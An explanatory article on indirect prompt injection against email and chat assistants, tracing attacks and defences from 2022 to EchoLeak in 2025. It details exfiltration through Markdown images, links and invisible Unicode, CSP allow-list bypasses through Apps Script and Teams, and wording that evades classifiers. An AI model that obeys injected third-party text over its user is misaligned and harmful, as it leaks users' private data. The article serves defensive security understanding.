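# Indirect prompt injection through summaries and drafts, and why layered guardrails fail to stop it

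## How text in an email can instruct the assistant that reads it

Indirect prompt injection attacks software that uses a large language model, an AI system that generates text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions in something the software will read for a user, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system or a malicious program. Some attackers hide the instructions, for example as white text on a white background, but Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

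Assistants that summarise mail and draft replies are an obvious target, since anyone who knows a user's address can send text that the assistant will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection and listed email as a way to deliver it. Vendors have since added guardrails, usually several in a row. Each guardrail is a single safeguard, such as a filter on what the model reads or writes.

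### From the mailbox to the prompt

In an invented example, Nora, who works for a manufacturer, asks her mail assistant to summarise the week's mail. One of the forty messages, from the finance director, says the company will pay at most €4.2 million for a warehouse, a limit the seller must not learn. Another, from a stranger, looks like an invitation to a trade fair, but it has a paragraph addressed to the assistant below the programme.

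A language model receives an email's text only if the application around it puts that text in the prompt, which is the model's input. Microsoft describes how this works in its training material for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. Copilot receives the user's request, adds relevant content from the user's data, and sends the result to the model. Adding this content is called "grounding", and the content includes emails, files, chats and meetings, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. Copilot then runs security and compliance checks on the model's answer before the user sees it.

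In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches first, puts the results into the prompt, and then generates the answer. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack in which one email got past three of Copilot's safeguards, explains that the retrieved text shifts the model's predictions. This lets an assistant answer questions about mail it never saw in training, but it also lets a hostile message steer the answer.

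Nora's prompt therefore contains text from three sources. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, wrote standing instructions about its task and limits. Nora wrote one sentence, and her forty correspondents, including the stranger, wrote the rest. The application joins all this text into a single sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Nora does not have to open the stranger's message, because her request for a summary puts it in the prompt. An attack that requires nothing from the victim beyond this kind of ordinary use is called a zero-click attack.

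Applications use special markers to show which text came from the operator and which from the user, and a developer can add labels around the emails. But these labels are tokens too, and the model gives them weight only because it learned to in training. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) show in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* that this can fail even without an attacker. They simulated a mail client using Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, and told the model never to act on requests in the emails. The user asked only for a summary. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked its recipient to confirm receipt, and the model called the function that sends mail.

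### Direct and indirect injection

The first public examples of prompt injection were direct, meaning that the attacker typed the prompt. In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an order to ignore the translation task and print something else, and GPT-3 did so. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Direct injections usually harm the operator, whose bot prints something embarrassing or reveals its standing instructions.

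In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly, and the assistant follows the attacker's instructions using the user's access to files and mail. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from "jailbreaking", a term he reserves for users who trick a model into breaking its own rules. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor that doesn't concern them.

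The border between them is not perfectly sharp. Greshake and colleagues mention a trick in which a website slips a hidden prompt into text that a visitor copies and then pastes into a chatbot. The attacker's words then arrive in the user's own turn. Security depends on who wrote the text, so untrusted content means any text the assistant reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote. The threat model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) counts emails, retrieved documents, web pages, the results of software tools, stored memory and the output of other AI agents as untrusted.

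### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison took the name from SQL injection, an attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A carelessly written program builds its query by joining fixed text that requests a user's record, whatever the visitor typed into the name field, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads the rest of the input as a further command, which might delete the whole table.

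The solution is a parameterised query, in which the program writes the query with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and passes the name separately. The query's structure is fixed before the name goes in, so the database treats the name only as data, whatever characters it contains, and nobody has to recognise hostile input. Narisetty and colleagues group this with similar repairs in operating systems, which now refuse to execute memory that holds data, and in websites, which encode visitors' text so that browsers cannot take it for page code. They argue that in all of these cases, structural changes worked where detecting hostile input had failed.

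Willison at first hoped for the same remedy, a way to call GPT-3 with two parameters, one for the instructions and one for the data. One GPT-3 variant already had separate fields for instruction and input, but injections placed in the input field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note that "parameterised prompts" looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

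A parameterised query depends on a parser, a program that uses the grammar of SQL to determine whether each character belongs to a command or a value. English has no such grammar. "Please send me the figures by Friday" is a command if Nora types it to her assistant and information if it appears in a colleague's email, but the wording doesn't show which it is. An engineer who posts as glyph makes this point in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022): "There's no formal syntax for AI like this, that's the whole point."

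David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who publishes under his first name and initial, thinks the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), he argued that the comparison leads web developers to expect a complete cure that may never come. A database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Filters that look for injections, training that ranks instructions above data, and labels around the data all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. Willison still uses the comparison to explain the cause of the problem, but he and David C agree about the lack of a complete cure.

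Willison (2025) argues that a filter that stops nearly every attack is not good enough, and uses SQL injection as a comparison. Correctly applied parameterised queries stop SQL injection every time, and a developer who makes a mistake with them can correct it and be fully protected again. A measure that worked 99% of the time would leave every database on the internet unsafe, because attackers could keep trying until they found the remaining 1%.

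Zverev and colleagues devised a way to measure how well a model separates instructions from data. They insert a short unrelated question, the probe, into a task, once among the instructions and once in the data. In one item, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If the probe is in the passage and the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered a question it should have treated as part of the passage. The separation score takes the probes the model answers when they are in the instructions and counts the share it leaves unanswered when they are in the data. On the formal version of the measure, a model that treated both inputs identically would score zero. No model they tested achieved high separation across the 9,160 items. Rewording the prompt and further training either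 helped little or made the models less useful.

Those models date from 2024, and their successors resist much better. Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* describes a public contest from June 2026 in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret from his assistant by email. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and about 6,000 attempts failed. This is real progress, though the operator's instructions expressly forbade the leak contestants were trying to cause, and Willison adds that 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. In the same month he reported on work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that the style of a text influences models more than the markers that show whose text it is, so an outsider's text written in the right style can pass for privileged text.

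### What the stranger can gain

Suppose the model follows the paragraph in the trade-fair invitation. Two different harms can result.

The stranger may want the warehouse price. The finance director's message is in the same prompt as the stranger's, so the model can copy the figure into whatever the stranger tells it to write. Getting private data out to the attacker is called exfiltration. It requires an exit path, which is a route by which the assistant's output causes data to leave or something to change. The ability to send mail or save files to a public place provides one. Microsoft also describes a much narrower route. If an outsider can observe whether the assistant used a certain tool, the assistant can reveal one bit of information by using it or not.

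The stranger's paragraph can also do harm without stealing anything. It might make the assistant write in its summary that the seller has withdrawn the warehouse from the market, or leave out the finance director's message. If Nora asks for a draft reply instead, the draft might contain a wrong account number. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues warned of models that give "arbitrarily wrong summaries" of emails from other senders. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, the user has to approve the text and press send. That stops the assistant from sending emails by itself, but it protects Nora from a false draft only if she notices the error.

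### How a picture carries a secret

Even an assistant that can only write answers on a screen often still has an exit path, because of the way the answer reaches the screen.

Many assistants write in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text that John Gruber released in 2004. Software converts it into HTML, the code of web pages. A link consists of the visible words in square brackets followed by the address in parentheses, as in `[programme](address)`. An exclamation mark in front turns it into an image, as in `![logo](address)`. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) also describes a reference form, in which the link contains only a label and the address is on a separate line elsewhere in the text. Both forms look the same on the finished page.

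A link does nothing until someone clicks on it, but the browser has to fetch an image to display it, and does so as soon as the answer appears. Its request to the server named in the image's address includes the full address. Any text can follow a question mark after the file name, as in `logo.png?v=4200000`, and the server receives that text with the request. The data can also be in the path or the server's name, and it can be encoded so that it looks like gibberish.

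To steal a price from Nora's mailbox, the stranger uses the paragraph to ask the model to find prices in her other messages and end its summary with an image from the stranger's server, with the price in the image's address. The model writes the summary and the image code. Nora's browser then requests the image, and the stranger reads the price, €4.2 million, in the server's log. Nora sees a small or broken image at the bottom of an otherwise good summary. A link also works, but Nora has to click it.

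A well-established web security defence can block the image. A site can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains from which a page may load images, scripts and other resources, and the browser blocks the rest. The part that governs images, `img-src` in web.dev's *Content security policy*, would limit Nora's assistant to showing images from its vendor's servers. The model might still write the stranger's image code into the summary, but the browser would not send the request.

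A CSP takes effect after the injection has succeeded. W3C's draft standard, *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), recommends it as an additional layer and expressly not as a first line of defence. Its protection also depends on which hosts are on its list. An entry with an asterisk allows every subdomain of a host. If any service there fetches outside addresses on request, the browser can send the secret to that service, which passes it on. A rule about images also has no effect on a link that Nora clicks.

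### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can turn an assistant that has all three against its user. Removing any one prevents this kind of theft, because the assistant then has no private data to steal, no exposure to the attacker's instructions, or no way to send the data out.

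A mail assistant gets the first two, private data and untrusted text, from the mailbox, which holds both the finance director's messages and those from strangers. Removing either would mean an assistant that cannot read confidential mail or cannot read mail from outside the company, and few customers would want that. The route by which data leaves is the easiest of the three to remove, and vendors have mostly focused on it. Willison lists fourteen products in which he saw such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT and Slack. He writes that almost all the vendors responded promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data had left. A false summary doesn't require all three conditions. It can work without private data or a way to send it out, as long as the prompt contains a stranger's text and the reader believes the result.

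## 2022 to early 2025: a new filter for each new attack

Developers began proposing repairs for prompt injection within a day of Goodside's first examples, and the repairs failed almost as quickly. Goodside added a warning to his translation prompt, telling GPT-3 that the text might contain directions designed to trick it and that it must not listen to them, but GPT-3 followed them anyway. On 12 September 2022, the day Willison named the attack, Goodside tried a stricter format, with the untrusted sentence in quotation marks as a string in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Brian Mastenbrook got past it with a text that contained its own closing quotation mark, a ready-made translation and then a new instruction, so the prompt read as if the first task had ended and a second had begun.

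Others suggested using a second AI prompt to check for injections. Marco Buono wrote an input that also asked the checker to report that nothing had happened, and it did. These were experiments with a bare model. Vendors later built more careful versions of the same ideas, since nobody had found an equivalent of the parameterised query.

### Attacks through web pages and email

In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues tested injections against a mock assistant built on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4. The assistant could search the web, read and send email, look up an address book and store notes. One email contained instructions to look up the user's contacts and forward the message to them, and the assistant complied. Any recipient with a similar assistant would then spread the email further, as a computer worm spreads. In another test the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes,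 and the attack resumed in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation. The mailbox and contacts were invented, so the tests did not show that any real mail product was vulnerable.

The same researchers also attacked a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in a page's code that told Bing Chat to find out the reader's real name without raising suspicion. One of them then posed as a journalist. Bing Chat asked friendly questions about the journalist's work, learned a name, and urged the user to open a link whose address contained the name spelled backwards. The researchers also used hidden instructions to make Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly.

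Bing Chat already had a guardrail that ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt. Greshake and colleagues found that such prompts still worked if they arrived through a web page. The guardrail checked what users typed, so it missed prompts in retrieved text.

### Closing the image route, 2023

Two months later, attackers could extract data without persuading anyone to click. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Samoilenko, 2023) described a website that added instructions to text copied from it. When a user pasted the text into ChatGPT, the instructions made it leak the chat through a Markdown image. The image was a single pixel, which made it almost invisible (Willison, 2023).

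Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak to several vendors that year, and each fixed it differently. In *Bing Chat* (Embrace The Red, 2023), he showed that a comment or an advertisement on a web page could steal other data from the same page. He reported this to Microsoft on 8 April, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed the problem. Judging from the outside, at least part of the fix was a CSP that let Bing Chat load images only from four Bing addresses. Anthropic took two weeks in July to change its assistant Claude. According to *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* (Embrace The Red, 2023), Claude stopped loading images automatically, and users had to click "Show Image" first. That ended the zero-click version of the attack, but the attack could still work if a user clicked.

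OpenAI at first declined to act. In November, a status list in *New Important Instructions* (Embrace The Red, 2023) marked six products as fixed and ChatGPT as "won't fix". In December, OpenAI added a check to ChatGPT's web version, which now sent an image's address to an OpenAI server to check that it was safe before loading the image. OpenAI didn't publish the server's rules, whereas anyone can read a CSP's list in the browser.

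Rehberger tested the check on the first day, as he describes in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Embrace The Red, 2023). An image URL containing a stolen email address failed the check. He then put a separate image on his server for each letter and digit, 36 in all, and nine of them loaded. With those nine he could leak short texts one character per request, and he extracted the word "hi". The leak was slow and conspicuous, but it still worked when he wrote the post. ChatGPT's iPhone app had no check, because OpenAI had put the check in the web page and would have to build it into each app separately.

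### Google Bard and the trusted domain

Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, gained access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs in September 2023. Anyone can share a Google document with someone else without asking, so an attacker could put instructions where Bard would find them. In *Hacking Google Bard* (Embrace The Red, 2023), Rehberger did this with a document that told Bard to display an image and put the first twenty words of the conversation in the image's address.

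Bard wrote the image code, but the browser blocked the image because Rehberger's server was not on the list of allowed addresses in Google's CSP. The list did include every address ending in google.com or googleusercontent.com, and Google's Apps Script service lets anyone write a small program and run it at script.google.com. Rehberger wrote one that copied any text sent with a request into a document he owned, then put the program's address in the image code. The CSP allowed that address, so the browser sent the request. By his own count, it took him ten tries to get the instructions right.

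Rehberger reported the attack on 19 September, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. Willison (2023) publicised the attack on 4 November as the first reported injection attack on Bard's new extensions. The weakness was in the CSP's allow-list, which included a domain where strangers could run programs. The fix left the CSP unchanged, and Bard still displayed images, so Rehberger concluded that Google had probably added a filter to keep data out of image addresses.

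The exemption for Google's own addresses appeared again in 2024 in Colab, Google's tool for writing and running code in a browser. Colab showed a confirmation page before opening a link, but Embrace The Red found that links to Google's domains, including links to Apps Script programs, skipped it. The bypass still worked when Rehberger described it. *Anatomy of a Hack* (Second Thoughts), discussing the Bard case, argued that complicated systems are unsafe because practical hacks are complicated. An attacker can use parts of a large system that its defenders had no reason to connect with a chatbot.

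### From images to links, 2024

The image leak kept reappearing in new products, and each vendor fixed it separately. Writer.com, which sells an AI writing tool, first replied that the problem was not a security issue, then blocked the leak two weeks later, on 19 December 2023 (PromptArmor, *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection*). Willison reported in January 2024 that Amazon had stopped its business assistant, Q, from writing any links. In June, GitHub disabled images from untrusted domains in its programming assistant, Copilot Chat (Willison, 2024).

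By that August, Google had known about the problem for almost a year. But in *Google AI Studio* (Embrace The Red, 2024), Rehberger found that AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, had no CSP for images, and the one on Bard did not protect it. His attempts with Markdown were unreliable, so he had the model write the image in HTML, and it loaded. Google fixed this quickly.

Where vendors had blocked images, attackers turned to links. In *Microsoft Copilot* (Embrace The Red, 2024), Rehberger described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that started with an email and combined several tricks:

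- The email told Copilot to search the mailbox for other messages, such as one with a login code, and Copilot did so without asking the user.
- Copilot wrote the contents of those messages in special Unicode characters that correspond to ordinary letters but don't appear on the screen.
- It put the invisible characters in a link to Rehberger's server, and the link looked short and harmless.
- When the user clicked, the browser sent the hidden text along with the address.

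Rehberger had reported the invisible characters by themselves on 17 January 2024. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that they would be serious as part of a larger attack, and in February he sent Microsoft a working attack that stole sales figures. By July it no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. The low rating was reasonable for the bug alone, since invisible text in a link harms nobody by itself, but it didn't reflect how useful the bug would be to an attacker who could already inject instructions and search the mailbox.

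In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor attacked Slack AI, which answers questions from a company's Slack messages, through a feature that worked as intended. Slack lets every member of a workspace search all public channels, and Slack AI searched them too, even those the user had never joined. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2024) describes how PromptArmor created a public channel whose only member was the attacker and posted an instruction there. A second user kept an API key, a password for software, in a private channel that the attacker couldn't open.

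When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the search put both messages into one prompt. Slack AI followed the attacker's instruction and showed an error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. Slack AI normally cites the messages behind an answer, but here it cited only the user's private channel, so the victim saw no trace of the attacker's post.

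PromptArmor reported this on 14 August. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient, because the information in PromptArmor's first video was in a public channel, which all members can search. But the attack used the public channel only to deliver the instruction, and the stolen key was in a private channel. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) patched the issue the same day. Slack wrote that the attack needed an existing account in the workspace and "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack AI had also begun to read uploaded files on 14 August. PromptArmor thought it very likely that someone without an account could now plant instructions in a PDF, though it had not tested this.

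In a chat program, a link can leak data even if nobody clicks it. Slack and Discord fetch each address posted in a chat to show a preview of the page. The request sends the full address, including any data in it, to the page's server, just as loading an image does. Rehberger pointed out that developers can turn off previews for messages their bots post in Slack, as Willison (2024) reported that August. The setting protects only the bots whose developers know to use it.

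### Scanning incoming text

By January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot had at least three guardrails against injected emails. Reddy and Gujral list a classifier for incoming text, redaction of links in the output, and a content security policy (CSP) with an allow-list of domains. The classifier is called XPIA, after Microsoft's abbreviation for indirect prompt injection.

A classifier of this kind is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the email before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Microsoft offers other developers one called Prompt Shields. Microsoft says it trained Prompt Shields on known injection techniques in several languages and updates it as new ones appear. If Prompt Shields flags a prompt, the application has to block it or take some other defensive step. With Google's classifier, Gemini gives no answer if every email or file contains malicious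 instructions. If only some do, Gemini leaves those out and answers from the rest.

This closed the gap that Greshake and colleagues had found in Bing Chat, since the filter now covered retrieved text as well as the user's own. But it had the same weakness as Buono's target, because a classifier has to judge text by its wording, which the attacker chooses. A classifier trained on past attacks is weakest against new ones, which is why both companies describe theirs as something they continually improve.

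### Marking the stranger's text

Some injections will get past any classifier, so the next guardrail is meant to make the main model treat the email as data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., March 2024) describes three ways to mark untrusted content. All three add a standing instruction that explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

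Delimiting, the simplest method, puts special symbols before and after the email. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so Nora's invitation would begin `You^are^invited^to^our^trade^fair`. Encoding converts the whole email into a code such as base64, which turns text into letters and digits that a capable model can still read.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested these on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. With no defence, more than 50% of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded when the task was to write a summary. Datamarking cut this to about 3% and encoding to zero. But GPT-3.5 did its ordinary tasks much worse on encoded text, so the researchers recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

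They acknowledged that an attacker who learns the delimiters can write them into an email and appear to close the marked section, so they advised against delimiting altogether. If the application puts markers only at spaces, an attack written without spaces gets none, so they suggested placing markers at random positions. They also suggested a new random marker for each request. An attacker has one chance in *N^k* of guessing a marker of *k* characters chosen from a set of *N*, which is one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of twenty.

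The choice of encoding also matters. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, and applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can therefore send an email already written in ROT13, and the application's own encoding step will turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues preferred base64 because they thought an attacker couldn't control its output in this way.

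They admitted that they didn't know why spotlighting works. Google later found a partial answer when it tried the method on emails for Gemini, placing a marker after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If that is right, the markers make some familiar attacks harder for the model to read but don't teach it whose text it is reading. A low success rate on a thousand variants of one attack is weak evidence that the method would stop others.

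Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control tones over the same line as voices. Hobbyists imitated the tones to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but the researchers saw no straightforward way to do the same with current language models.

### Training models to rank instructions

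A group at Berkeley had already tried to build something like that separate channel. In February 2024, Chen, Piet and colleagues proposed in *StruQ* that developers pass the instruction and the data as separate inputs, as they do with a parameterised query. A program in front of the model joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. This stops the strongest form of Mastenbrook's trick, in which the attacker uses the system's own markers to fake a finished answer and a new instruction.

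The model then needs training to respect the boundary. Chen and colleagues added extra instructions to the data in some of the training examples and trained the model to give the answer it should give without them. Training makes the desired answer *y_w* more probable for an input *x* that contains an injection, by minimising −log *p*(*y_w* | *x*). In tests on the open models Llama and Mistral, each handwritten attack succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attack that used the model's internal workings to search for an effective string of characters still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%. The researchers wrote that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

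In October 2024, *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri et al., 2024), which shares some authors with StruQ, attributed the remaining failures to StruQ's training, which never shows the model a wrong answer. In a system that chooses between a few categories, making the right one more likely makes the others less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that the desired one can become more likely without the attacker's becoming much less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on both answers and teaches the model to prefer the desired one. Handwritten attacks then failed every time, and the success rate of optimised attacks fell mostly below 10%. The researchers took this as a sign that SecAlign would also resist attacks not yet invented, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) soon found both StruQ and SecAlign weaker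 than first reported.

In April 2024 OpenAI proposed a ranking with more than two levels. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full control of the machine. It ranked the operator's instructions first, the user's second, and text from tools, such as a web page or an email, last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones. A bot that sells cars, for example, should answer in Spanish if asked but should not agree to sell a car for a dollar.

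To train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking, the researchers split harmless requests into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels and taught the model to follow all of them. For attacks, they taught it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. A second model, rewarded whenever an injection worked, wrote the injections for web pages. Resistance improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including injections through tools other than browsing. The trained model sometimes refused harmless requests that looked like attacks.

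Wallace and colleagues took a shortcut for text from tools and treated every instruction in it as hostile. That rule suits summaries, where the assistant should never act on requests in an email. It works less well when Nora wants the assistant to deal with the requests in a colleague's message, and Wallace and colleagues listed the rule among the things to refine. They also wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks". According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini. Researchers are still extending it, and *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels.

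### Checking the answer on its way out

The last guardrails are designed for cases where an injection has already succeeded. Link redaction is a program that removes links to outside addresses from the model's answer before the answer appears. It doesn't have to interpret the email, but it must recognise every way of writing a link.

Google describes its own version in the most detail. According to *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (Google, 2025), Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses. It also checks links against Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous websites, and replaces bad ones with "suspicious link removed". This check depends on what Google knows about a site, and Google may have no record of a new server that an attacker has set up for one theft. After redaction, the browser applies domain restrictions such as a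 CSP.

### Why vendors chose layers

Both companies explained their strategy in the middle of 2025, when most of these guardrails were in place. Microsoft called indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of how language models work. It divided its defences into probabilistic ones, such as Prompt Shields and spotlighting, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Microsoft preferred deterministic defences but wrote that nobody yet knew how to detect injections deterministically, so it used probabilistic defences to make attacks harder and deterministic ones to limit the damage. It compared this to the protections in operating systems that keep a programming error from becoming a break-in. Where neither kind of defence was enough, it relied on the user to approve an action.

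Microsoft also wrote that it looks at the whole class of bugs behind each report. After Rehberger's report on images, for example, it also blocked certain untrusted links. Still, its deterministic defences don't guarantee that data can't leak. Bard's CSP was also deterministic, and the browser applied its list of allowed addresses correctly every time, but the data left through an address on the list.

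Google argued on more economic grounds that guardrails at each stage, from the model's training to the display of its answer, raise the "difficulty, expense, and complexity" of an attack and push attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or need more resources. Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, likewise wrote that defending against these attacks requires multiple layers. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) recommended combining conventional security controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning.

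Nobody promised a cure in these statements. Earlier in 2025 Google had written on its security blog that no "silver bullet" would solve the problem entirely, and had put its hopes in automated testing, monitoring, heuristic defences and ordinary security engineering. Willison agreed that there was no silver bullet but doubted that heuristic defences would be enough to deploy such systems responsibly. In April 2023 he had proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models, only one of which would read untrusted text. Companies kept adding filters to their products instead. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) switched on another, which checks incoming email for injections and quarantines the messages it flags with the highest confidence before an assistant can read them.

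## June 2025: EchoLeak, one email past three safeguards

On 11 June 2025 the security start-up Aim Security published EchoLeak, an attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. The victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past the XPIA classifier, the link redaction and the CSP. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains each step from the attacker's side.

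The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated it 7.5. According to GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, the two disagreed on whether the damage extended beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could alter data as well as read it. Both judged that an attacker could carry out the attack easily, without an account or any action by the victim.

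Reddy and Gujral assume that the attacker can email one of the company's employees but cannot use Copilot, which only employees can access. The email contains only text, so a spam filter has no malicious attachment to find. The employee occasionally uses Copilot for ordinary work.

### Getting the email into the prompt

Copilot searches the user's data for material relevant to each question, so the attacker's email had to be among the results. Many retrieval systems cut texts into chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, and the system retrieves the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. Ravia assumed for simplicity that Copilot works this way, since Microsoft has not published the details.

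An email about one subject will match only a few questions. To match more, an attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the system will cut into many chunks. Ravia calls both methods "RAG spraying", after retrieval-augmented generation. Aim chose the long email.

The researchers first considered repeating the same instructions with small alterations, such as random extra characters or a 5 in place of an s. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. They tried this on an embedding model from OpenAI and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, so they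 couldn't work out which alterations would spread the copies' embeddings evenly.

The email they used was much simpler. Each section was presented as the complete guide to some office matter, such as onboarding new employees or leaves of absence, and contained the same instructions. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

Suppose Nora discusses the warehouse purchase with Copilot, then asks in the same chat how to apply for leave. Copilot's search finds the attacker's "guide". The chat history still contains the €4.2 million price limit, so the limit and the attacker's instructions are now in the same prompt.

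Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. But in Ravia's account, the theft happens only when the user asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the email. The attack is still zero-click, since asking such questions is normal use of Copilot, but the attacker could not choose when the theft happened or be sure what else would be in the prompt.

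### Instructions addressed to a person

The XPIA classifier should have stopped the email before it reached the model. Aim got past it by writing the instructions as if they were meant for the recipient. The text never mentioned Copilot, an assistant or AI.

Microsoft wanted to block any text that would take control of Copilot, but its classifier could only detect text that looked like an injection. The EchoLeak email was worded as a request to its human reader, so it looked like ordinary mail. Copilot still followed the request, because a language model can act on an instruction that isn't addressed to it.

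Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. Better examples would probably catch some of these emails. But people often email each other to ask for information to be looked up and passed on, and a classifier that blocked every such request would block much legitimate mail. Ravia calls detecting an email like Aim's "inherently difficult", though not impossible.

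The attacker's instructions were now in the prompt, but the attacker had not gained anything yet, because Copilot showed its answers only to the employee and could not send an email by itself.

### A second way to write a link

The instructions were for the reader to pick out the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot would then put that address in its answer as a link.

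Copilot's link redaction was meant to remove every external address from the answer, but it caught only links in the common Markdown form. It missed reference-style links, which put the address on a separate line, and Aim found several variants of these that also got through.

The software that displayed the answer also turned the reference-style Markdown link into a working link. A redaction program that used the same Markdown rules as the display would not have missed it.

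The attacker could now leak the price with one click from Nora. She would see a link in an answer about leave, and if she followed it, the price would appear in the attacker's server log.

### From one click to none

To avoid needing a click, the researchers replaced the link with an image, which the browser fetches automatically. Copilot's redaction covered images in the common form but again missed the reference form, so the image code reached Nora's browser. The CSP then blocked the image because the attacker's server was not a permitted image source, which meant the attacker still needed a click.

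Ravia reproduces the CSP's list of about thirty entries. Several covered every subdomain of a large Microsoft service, including SharePoint, where companies keep shared sites and files, and Teams, which is used for chat and meetings. The researchers searched the permitted services for one that would fetch an outside address on request.

The researchers first found a route through SharePoint, which retrieved outside material to embed in a page. Microsoft's server made the request, so the content security policy (CSP) in the user's browser didn't apply to it. But the victim had to sign in to SharePoint and accept an invitation to the attacker's site, which few people would do for a stranger.

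A Teams service, which Reddy and Gujral describe as part of the system that produces previews, did the same without an invitation. The image's address pointed to Teams and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen data in it. Because Teams was on the list, the browser sent the request. Teams then fetched the second address, and the data arrived in the attacker's log without the user clicking anything.

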